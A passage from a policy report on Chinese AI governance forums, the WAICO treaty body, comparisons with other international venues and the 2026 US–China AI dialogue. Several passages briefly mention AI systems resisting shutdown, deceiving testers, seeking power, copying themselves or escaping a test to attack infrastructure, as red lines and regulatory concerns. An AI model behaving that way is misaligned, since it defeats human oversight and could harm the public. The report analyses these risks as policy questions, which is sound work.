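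He suggests that WAICO could produce "hard law", meaning binding rules, in the form of principles and guidelines that need no separate treaty. This seems to read too much into the functions he lists. Members agreed to "align and coordinate" their governance rules, which they can do without letting the Council impose a rule on a state that voted against it. A binding guideline would need a clearer basis, or each member would have to write it into its own law.

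WAICO's membership also limits its reach. The companies with the strongest public models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are based in the United States, which has not joined. The only frontier developers whose home government is a member are Chinese. A WAICO safety standard would therefore not cover the most capable systems, except where an American company sold its products in a member country that had made the standard compulsory.

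This could also be an advantage. Most of the other signatories will buy or download AI more often than they build it, and many will use Chinese models, so they have an interest in knowing which ones are unsafe. When CAICT tested open Chinese coding models in 2025, it withheld most of their names. If WAICO's members asked for named results as a condition of aligning their standards with China's, Chinese developers would face a demand for openness from customers whom Beijing wants to please.

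No founding member has gone that far in public. At the Wuzhen conference in November 2026, Vladimir Pertsov, a senior official in the Belarusian president's administration, said that no country could solve AI's security problems alone. BelTA's *Pertsov* (2026) reports that he wanted WAICO's members to exchange methods, technology and legal practice. He also hoped to hold training and jointly develop standards at the application centres that Xi had promised. He did not ask for tests of the models that Belarus would receive.

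WAICO's support for open-source AI could even undermine safety, depending on how WAICO provides it. Free models are probably the quickest way for a poor country to obtain advanced AI, but they also carry the risks that TC260 has listed for open models, such as users removing safeguards. Article 3 encourages the joint ecosystem, and Magliveras mentions no duty to test a model before sharing it.

### A voice for the Global South

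Chinese officials present WAICO mainly as a service to developing countries. Xi called it a major step in answering "the call of the Global South", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) in Botswana's Daily News. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues at more length that technology is advancing quickly while governance is fragmented and lags behind, and that developing countries are badly under-represented in deciding the rules.

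The complaint about representation is fair. Britain and South Korea organised the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, and most of the companies that made those commitments are American, European or Chinese. At WAICO, Togo would have the same vote as China. Many of its signatories have had little part in setting the terms of AI safety work, and they signed voluntarily.

In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected the country's commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, and welcomed the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not name a project, a sum of money or a rule that Ethiopia hoped to obtain.

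Sceptics can reply that an equal vote gives a member little influence if another member sets the agenda. Magliveras describes WAICO as "devised and so far executed by one state". China proposed the organization, hosted the signing and will host the headquarters, and it has far more AI specialists to send to meetings than Togo or Laos. A government that relies on China for training places or infrastructure may also hesitate to vote against it.

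These are serious objections, but they apply to many international organisations with a powerful host or donor, and small states have often used such bodies to obtain things they could not get alone. Evidence of how much influence other members have should come fairly soon, once the Council elects its first chair and chooses the head of the Secretariat. If both come from China or its close partners, equal representation will look mostly formal. If a chair from Brazil or Kenya managed to put a subject on the agenda that China opposed, that would suggest equal representation has some practical effect.

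### A channel for Chinese standards and exports

The functions in Article 3 also suit China's commercial interests. Chinese companies would probably be the main suppliers on a platform that matches supply and demand, because no other signatory has an AI industry close to the size of China's. Common technical standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to sell the same product in many countries. A joint open-source ecosystem would help developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open models are among the best available.

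RCC's account of the agreement lists its three main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. This gives some idea of what the post-Soviet members noticed in the agreement. Six of RCC's member states signed it on 16 July, and of these probably only Russia and Kazakhstan have much prospect of supplying AI to others on any scale.

This reading fits the text better than the idea that WAICO is chiefly a safety body, but it doesn't mean that members are being exploited. A hospital system in Tanzania may be better off with an affordable Chinese model than with an American one that is too expensive, and common standards can make it easier to change suppliers later. But if a standard is written around one country's products, changing becomes harder, and members that gained cheap access at first would later depend on that country's suppliers.

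WAICO's voting rule gives small states some protection, because China would need either consensus or two-thirds of the votes to adopt a standard. But the rule applies only inside the Council, and China can pursue much the same cooperation through bilateral deals, where no other state can object. For example, the Belarusian academy of sciences and Jilin University agreed to set up a joint AI laboratory in September 2026, before WAICO had received its first ratification. A small state may be safer negotiating standards in a group of 38 than alone with China.

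### Rival or partner of the United Nations

Under its founding agreement, WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote convergence with the UN's own process on AI. Guterres's presence at the signing gave it some diplomatic approval, but WAICO is independent of the UN. China founded it less than three years after releasing the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

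Magliveras thinks the UN's weakness created the opening for WAICO. He argues that the UN's resolutions, new scientific panel and dialogue on AI governance cannot produce binding rules, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty on regulating AI. He asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of its deliberations if WAICO did produce such rules. He considers global regulation the UN's job, harshly criticizes its failure to do it, and is not surprised that newcomers "will try to usurp it".

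His argument depends on WAICO succeeding where the UN has not, and the agreement gives little reason to expect that. WAICO has no clear power to make binding rules either. Its 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and they do not include the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies. The UN has at least brought the United States and China into the same discussions.

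Magliveras also mentions a July 2026 article for a Russian expert council on BRICS, in which A. Sytnik suggests that WAICO could be an offshoot of BRICS and of the group's 2025 statement on AI governance. Several BRICS members have signed, including Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. But so have Pakistan, Serbia, Georgia, Kenya and Togo, which are outside the group, so WAICO is already broader than BRICS.

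Magliveras cites Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Carnegie Endowment, May 2026) for a more modest possibility, that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. This would not require binding powers. Governments could agree on a position in Shanghai and then repeat it at the UN as the view of 38 countries instead of one. Article 3 already asks them to "build policy consensus". Basu's paper came out two months before the signing, and WAICO's members have not yet held a Council session at which they could try this.

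## How do the Chinese forums compare with other international venues?

The Chinese forums involve many developing countries that have had little part in Western-led work on AI safety, but they have produced less joint testing and less published follow-up. No international venue, Chinese or Western-led, can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Chinese and US officials also held a first direct AI dialogue in September 2026. Days later, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff it.

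### The other venues in brief

- **AI summits:** Governments have met at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.
- **Network of safety institutes:** Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and others launched the network in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is outside it.
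- **United Nations:** In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.
- **OECD and G7:** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD publishes companies' reports on how they apply it.
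- **Council of Europe:** This human rights organisation, which is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.
- **International AI Safety Report:** Yoshua Bengio chairs this review of the scientific evidence, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The second full edition came out in February 2026. China nominated an expert to its advisory panel.

The table compares these venues with the main Chinese ones. The columns on frontier risk and technical capacity are judgements based on what each venue has published or done.

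| Venue | China and the United States | Legal force | Attention to frontier risk | Technical capacity | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC | China hosts; official US presence unclear | None | Growing, in general terms | Experts attend, but no testers | A new text each year, no progress reports |
| CnAISDA | Chinese members; has hosted US delegates | None | High | Belongs to its members | Occasional events |
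| WAICO | China in, US out | Treaty, probably not yet in force | Low | None yet | Council has not met |
| AI summits | Both | None | High at first, lower since 2025 | None of their own | Some companies published frameworks |
| Network of institutes | US in, China out | None | High | High | Joint tests |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Both, with US objections | None | One subject among many | Scientists, but no laboratory | Regular reports and meetings |
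| OECD and G7 | US in, China out | None | Medium | Analysts, but no model testing | Published company reports |
| Council of Europe treaty | US signed; China out | Binds states that ratify it | Low | None | Parties report on what they have done |
| International AI Safety Report | China nominated an expert; US did not back the 2026 edition | None | Its main subject | Scientists, but no laboratory | New editions and updates |
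| US–China dialogue | Only these two | Political agreement | High | Depends on whom each government sends | Second exchange due in November 2026 |

### Who takes part

China and the United States have both attended the AI summits, but after Bletchley they did not endorse the same summit text again for more than two years. China took part in Seoul without signing the ministers' statement. In Paris, China signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. China and the United States then both endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

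The United Nations has the widest membership. It convened all 193 member states for the first Global Dialogue, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing by the American think tank Brookings. The United States is a reluctant participant. In autumn 2025, a White House adviser told the Security Council that Washington rejected centralised global governance of AI, and in February 2026 the United States voted against the proposed members of the scientific panel.

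China and the United States are also each absent from several venues that the other prefers. China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe, and the United States has not joined WAICO. These absences affect which developers each venue can reach. G7 leaders met executives from frontier AI companies in Évian, France, in 2026, while the only frontier developers based in a WAICO country are Chinese.

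WAICO and WAIC do better than the G7 at involving countries that buy or download AI instead of building it. The UN also involves these countries, and it has American and European members as well. WAICO's advantage over the UN is probably practical, since China offers training places and application centres as part of its diplomacy. Small governments with few AI specialists may also struggle to attend every meeting. Brookings counts the G7 summit, the UN Dialogue, two other UN meetings on digital technology and the run-up to WAIC within about six weeks. The offer of training gives these governments a good reason to choose Shanghai.

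### Legal force

Only WAICO and the Council of Europe have treaties on AI. WAICO's agreement creates an organisation and sets out how its members will vote and fund it, whereas the European treaty requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, while WAICO's agreement takes effect after any three.

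Neither treaty would help much with a dangerous frontier model. The European one excludes national security, does not require developers to test for dangerous abilities, and gives governments some choice in how they apply its principles to private companies. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing alone does not bind the country to carry it out.

Everything else in the table rests on political promises. These can still have an effect, as the company frameworks published after the Seoul summit show, and officials can agree on them much faster than on a treaty. WAIC's documents are weaker commitments than the summit declarations. No delegation signed WAIC's 2026 statement, while the governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration put their names to it.

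### Attention to frontier risk

The AI summits and WAIC have moved in opposite directions. The Bletchley summit was about the risks of frontier AI, and at Seoul companies promised to set limits for severe risks. Later hosts changed the theme, and the Paris "Action" summit and New Delhi "Impact" summit gave more space to investment, access and public benefits. WAIC began as a trade fair but now publishes official texts on frontier AI.

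WAIC now covers the subjects that the summits cover, but unlike the Seoul summit, it has not obtained public promises from named developers.

The International AI Safety Report is a more useful source of evidence on these risks than any summit declaration. It assesses what researchers know about misuse, malfunction and loss of control, and leaves policy to governments. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited it in a May 2026 essay to argue that AI's abilities were advancing quickly and that managing the risks had become a global issue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises the essay, which also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

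The UN panel could take over part of this role because more governments had a say in creating it. But it has to cover AI's effects on economies and societies as well as the risks of the most capable models. A general report from the panel and a detailed one from Bengio's group would serve different readers, but the same few experts would need time to work on both.

### Testing and follow-up

Like CnAISDA, the international network of safety institutes has no laboratory of its own and depends on its members' engineers. Its members, unlike CnAISDA's, test models together. They have run several joint exercises, including tests in different languages and tests of AI agents, to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. Understanding this could give an institute more confidence in results from abroad.

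Chinese laboratories would be useful in these exercises, since many of the world's most widely used open models are Chinese. If the network started with one of those models, the laboratories could take part without China becoming a member. The obstacle is mostly political, because American officials are wary of technical contact with Chinese institutes.

The OECD follows up on the G7 code of conduct in a way that Chinese bodies could copy. Companies that apply the code answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. CAICT also asked signatories of its commitments to report on their safety work, but it has no similar public collection of their answers.

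The OECD's method is weak because nobody checks whether the companies' answers are true, but outsiders can still compare companies and look for promises that disappear the following year. WAIC publishes a new document each July but doesn't report what anyone did about the previous one.

### The US–China talks, from Geneva to Washington

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation about American restrictions on technology. The two governments published no joint statement and set no date for another round.

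In November 2024, after the Geneva talks, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with this agreement, while Sheehan's account emphasises that the talks stalled. Both descriptions are fair, because the presidents settled one important principle but created no way to check that either country follows it, and their governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for almost two years.

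The talks restarted after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not yet formally announced it, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed it in interviews.

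The two sides described the purpose differently. Bessent wanted to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent's aim would be hard to reconcile with China's support for open models, because a developer cannot keep a downloadable model away from criminals. Xie's wording could cover other subjects but does not commit China to any restriction.

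Chinese scholars made more specific suggestions, which AI Safety in China collected around the time of the visit:

- **Xiao Qian** of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She proposed exchanges on testing methods, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, and a way to communicate about incidents. She was concerned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.
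- **Sun Chenghao**, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the agreement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and to add detailed rules for assessing risks. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines.
- **Cai Cuihong** of Fudan University supported sharing incident reports and testing methods if both countries did so equally. She wrote that China would not accept a passive role in a system of risk assessment that the United States had designed alone.

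These scholars do not speak for the government, but their proposals overlap with what the two governments agreed in September, particularly on incidents. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said safety talks would also benefit the US by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it could also make Chinese officials more careful about what they reveal.

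Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. The first AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent called his meeting with the Chinese side on trade and AI "very successful".

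Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American fact sheet on the visit. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI together with the Chinese government's version. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differed on the following points:

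| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred replacement for "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government still used "artificial intelligence" in its own announcement, so an American account of what Xi agreed to is not always a reliable guide to what China will do.

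The name could also confuse people who know the field, where "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. A channel limited to such systems would not cover a present-day model that escaped from a test and broke into a bank. The Chinese wording clearly covers that case, and the American wording probably does too, since Trump uses the new term for AI in general.

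### Who runs the dialogue

Sheehan had expected China's economic planner or the foreign ministry's arms control department to lead, but the September dialogue took place within the trade talks. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge (主管部门) without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). The foreign ministry therefore does not seem to be running the talks, though it may still take part.

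The trade channel has a practical advantage because its negotiators meet often and have direct access to both presidents, but they may trade AI safety against other things. A Chinese negotiator could offer a promise on model testing in return for easier access to chips, or an American could delay a safety meeting during a quarrel over tariffs. Trade negotiators also need specialists to explain how a model works, and neither government has published a list of attendees.

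A reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington meant that China had moved closer to the American approach to governance. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, replied that China still considered the United Nations the main channel. But he also called the talks with the United States "an important pathway" for AI development, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). These positions are compatible if the two countries use the bilateral talks for urgent matters and the UN for general rules. Smaller countries may then worry that the important decisions will be made in talks that exclude them.

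China and the United States also have unofficial contacts that can continue when official talks stop. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has worked with Brookings on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Scholars can test an idea in such meetings before an official has to defend it, but they cannot promise that their governments will accept it.

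### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would be a modest but useful step, because a laboratory can explain how it tests for hacking ability without revealing its country's models.

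Xi and Trump talked for about an hour, and AI was one of several subjects. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as a point of agreement. The two presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and that plan could include AI.

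The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account does not mention it, and relying on the American version alone would be unwise after the disagreement over "super intelligence". "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could describe an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds.

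It is not clear whether the AI dialogue due by November took place. By early December there was no public report of a separate session, although officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for an online event on 23 November, described both the dialogue and the incident channel as works in progress. If officials missed the date, a few weeks' delay would matter less than failing to agree on how the channel should work.

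APEC is another forum that includes both countries. Its leaders published a declaration, listed by APEC (2026), and a statement on building an Asia-Pacific community, in Xinhua's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望 建设亚太共同体，促进共同繁荣* (2026). APEC works by consensus and does not make binding rules, so members cannot use either text to restrain a developer.

Other disputes could easily interrupt the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American limits on advanced AI chips. The consultant George Chen told Ng that the two sides might begin with farm trade, where they can show results more easily than on AI or chip controls. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

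### A test case: a model that can attack power grids

To compare what the different venues could do, suppose a Chinese company has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in power grid software and write working attacks. The company plans to publish the weights in two weeks. Its researchers have told their managers about the danger, but nobody outside the company knows.

| Body | Test the model before release? | Share a warning? | Ask the developer to wait? |
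|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Yes, through the CAC | Yes, with any government it chooses | Yes, with legal pressure if necessary |
| CnAISDA's members | Only if the developer agrees | Informally | Informally |
| WAICO | No | It has no procedure yet | It could only make a request |
| Network of safety institutes | No access | Among its members, if one of them finds out | Informally |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | In a later report, too slow for this case | Only in general terms |
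| US–China channel | No | Yes, if the governments treat it as an incident | One government could ask the other to intervene |

**Testing the model.** In the two weeks before release, the company decides which outsiders see the model, unless the CAC demands access. The American and British institutes could start work only after the company had published the weights, unless it had invited them in earlier. By then the model is public, though testers can still help electricity companies defend themselves.

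OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep the weights of their leading models private and do not officially offer their services in China, so Chinese testers would have to rely on what the companies publish or what the US government tells the Chinese government. China therefore has more to gain than the United States from exchanging test results, which gives American negotiators some leverage and a reason to hesitate.

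Rival companies could in principle test each other's models, but that is difficult even within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. It would be much harder for Chinese and American companies to exchange unreleased models, because each side would also have to worry about export controls and espionage.

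The US–China channel is the best fit for sharing warnings. Bessent said either country should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The missing definition of an incident matters most here. Both governments would surely call it an incident if the model had escaped from a test and shut down a foreign power station, but in this example the company has only discovered what its model can do. Chinese officials may prefer not to tell a rival about such a powerful tool. A useful agreement would therefore cover dangerous test results as well as accidents, and would state how severe a result must be before a government has to report it and how many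 hours it has to do so.

Zhipu is the only Chinese developer known to have a policy of telling a regulator about such results, so the Chinese government might not receive a warning that it could pass on. If it did, officials would still have to decide which ministry should contact the Americans. The trade negotiators who set up the dialogue are unlikely to be on duty overnight, whereas a national cybersecurity emergency team might be.

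Most countries with power grids would not be included in these communications. China could use WAICO to warn its members, and the foreign institutes could tell one another, but neither group has a public duty to inform the rest of the world. National cybersecurity teams already exchange technical warnings across borders, including through associations that include China's team. They could tell grid operators which flaws to repair without identifying the model that found them. This would probably be the most useful warning for an electricity company in Laos or Kenya.

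Any of these bodies could write to the developer asking it to wait, but only the Chinese government could make it comply, for example by refusing to let it register the model or by using export controls if the law covered it. The United States has used export controls to restrict an Anthropic model. An international request would therefore have to go through the developer's home government.

An earlier promise by the company might also help. If it had published a clear threshold for hacking ability under the Seoul commitments, foreign governments could ask it to apply its own rule. The Chinese commitments would give them no such rule. WAIC's call for prudence would support a request to delay, though the company could reply that it was already being prudent.

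Washington could use the new channel to ask Beijing for a delay of, say, one month, so that grid operators in both countries could repair their software. The Chinese government would have reason to agree, because criminals could use a published model against Chinese power stations as easily as American ones. But Cai's insistence on equal treatment suggests that Beijing would want Washington to promise in return to ask the same of an American company.

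## Have these bodies changed what the Chinese government does about AI risk?

These bodies have probably changed what the government does only a little so far. Experts who work through them were writing about loss of control before Xi Jinping's first known mention of it, in 2026, and some of their ideas have reached official documents. But official warnings became sharper mainly after it became clear that year how well AI models could hack. As of early December, no known Chinese rule required developers to test for loss of control, or to hold back a model that failed such a test.

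### How a scientist's warning might reach a ministry

If these bodies have influence, their ideas should later appear in what the government does. For example, scientists might describe a danger, state think tanks explain it to officials, leaders mention it in speeches, and a ministry write a rule. Officials can drop the idea at any stage. They can also get it from foreign news or their own engineers, so a phrase that appears first in a scientist's statement and then in a leader's speech is weak evidence that the scientist persuaded the leader.

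The scientists' part is well documented. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023. In March 2024 the participants met in Beijing, where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement with five red lines. They wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
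- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

Several Chinese participants in the dialogues, including Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, are also associated with CnAISDA and have access to officials. Chinese scientists and diplomats have sometimes warned about AI risk at the same meeting. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, where Zeng Yi warned about extinction, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke of preventing AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

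Both speeches are in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Zhang presumably had his speech ready before Zeng spoke, so the meeting is better evidence that diplomats already knew the argument than that Zeng persuaded them.

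State think tanks have taken up similar warnings. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry wrote that people could use AI to design toxins or work out how best to spread a pathogen. One of the researchers had helped draft several of the government's five-year plans. The group recommended listing technologies that have both peaceful and harmful uses and registering the institutions and people who work with them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that Chinese regulations and standards had until then contained little on these risks, apart from TC260's framework.

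In November 2025 the CAC's World Internet Conference also published a report by about 40 experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. According to AI Safety in China, the experts wrote that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival" and described how people might lose control as AI approaches superintelligence. Publication doesn't show that the CAC agreed with the report, but its officials almost certainly knew of the argument when they raised the same risk ten months later.

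### What leaders have said since 2025

| Date | Speaker | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, in Davos | Unchecked AI competition as a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| January 2026 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | Loss of control, in a discussion of future technologies |
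| 8 July 2026 | Xi, to scientists | AI as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, at WAIC | Measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI |
| By 10 September 2026 | The CAC | Loss of control, and AI's role in biological risks |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Six risks, starting with political security |

Ding said in Davos that a driver cannot confidently step on the accelerator without working brakes, Concordia AI reported. He heads the Party commission on science and technology, so his remark carried more weight than a diplomatic courtesy would.

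The April 2025 study session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. It called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in what Concordia AI considered one of the most specific passages on safety in any high-level Chinese document. But the official summary did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely spoken about large models in public. If scientists worried about extinction had been setting the agenda, the Politburo would probably have heard from one of them. Concordia AI suggests that DeepSeek's success may have prompted the leadership's interest.

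Xi's first warning about losing control of AI in particular is harder to date. In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati treats the January remarks as a warning about new technologies in general and the Shanghai speech as his first known mention of the risk from AI. But *Technological trade-offs*, a press article from April 2026, reports that Xi had already raised a possible technical loss of control over frontier AI in a speech early that year. The date matters because a warning early in the year would predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April and alarmed governments with its hacking ability.

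Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes Xi's July speech to scientists as a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xi was addressing a domestic audience and was otherwise upbeat about technology.

The wording of these texts offers some clues about who followed whom. The phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response appeared in the Politburo summary of April 2025, long before TC260 used it in the 2026 version of its framework, so in that case the committee followed the leadership. "Loss of control" seems to have moved in the other direction. TC260 made preventing it a principle in September 2025, and Zeng's group wrote about it that November, before Xi's first known use of the term. That order fits the idea that experts persuaded leaders, although Xi's speechwriters could also have taken the term directly from the international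 debate.

### What does Xi mean by loss of control?

The word Xi used, 失控, is an everyday term that can also describe a skidding car. Arcesati thinks he probably meant AI systems that get out of control. She is less sure that China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether a model's goals match what people intended.

Arcesati found evidence on both sides. Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), and the first term may reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. But the day before his speech, the Party's leading theory journal published an essay that treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. In this sense, a society could lose control if people stopped making decisions, even if no model disobeyed an order.

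According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control either, and generally treats it as the opposite of control. The meaning therefore depends on what the government wants to control. Arcesati points out that "controllable" (可控), a much older term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that criticised the Party could be uncontrollable in the political sense even if it did exactly what its user asked.

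The technical meaning is much clearer in TC260's texts, which describe models that resist shutdown and deceive testers. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in a commentary published on the CAC's website, writing that the 2025 framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity", according to China Daily. The regulator was willing to publish an argument about human survival, but a researcher's commentary is weak evidence of what Xi meant ten months later. Xi may also have chosen the term because security officials and AI scientists could both support it.

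### Why frontier risk may still be a low priority

CAICT's decision in November 2025 to give loss of control a medium-to-low priority is the most direct evidence that officials were not treating it as urgent. The think tank had already considered the danger. ChinAI notes that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", and that its 2025 report on AI governance listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks.

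CAICT made that ranking a year ago, before the hacking scares of 2026. Other parts of the government have less of a stake in promoting AI and might rank the risks differently.

The state security minister ranked them differently, but not in a way that would reassure scientists such as Yao. Chen Yixin's first concern was that hostile forces would use generative AI to spread political rumours and threaten the system of government. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, lists the others:

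- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- espionage and data leaks
- foreign technology controls and monopolies
- decisions by algorithms in the running of society
- the effects of AI on warfare

Martin's list does not include an AI system escaping its operators. In April 2025 Chen had repeated the slogan that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", which Concordia AI took as a sign of concern about loss of control. That reading was generous, because "controllable" has several meanings.

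Chen called for China to quickly create a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But he wanted the system to support development. In David Cowhig's translation of the article, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

The Chinese government's response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to interpret. On 12 September 2026, he published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, or "pacing", which he said would need China's cooperation. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presented this as a dismissal of calls to slow down.

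But Guo does not argue against pacing itself in the remarks quoted by Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Amodei had combined pacing with measures to keep China behind, because he believed a Chinese lead would endanger the world. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. Restricting access to those data centres would hurt Chinese developers especially badly. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they use through partners overseas.

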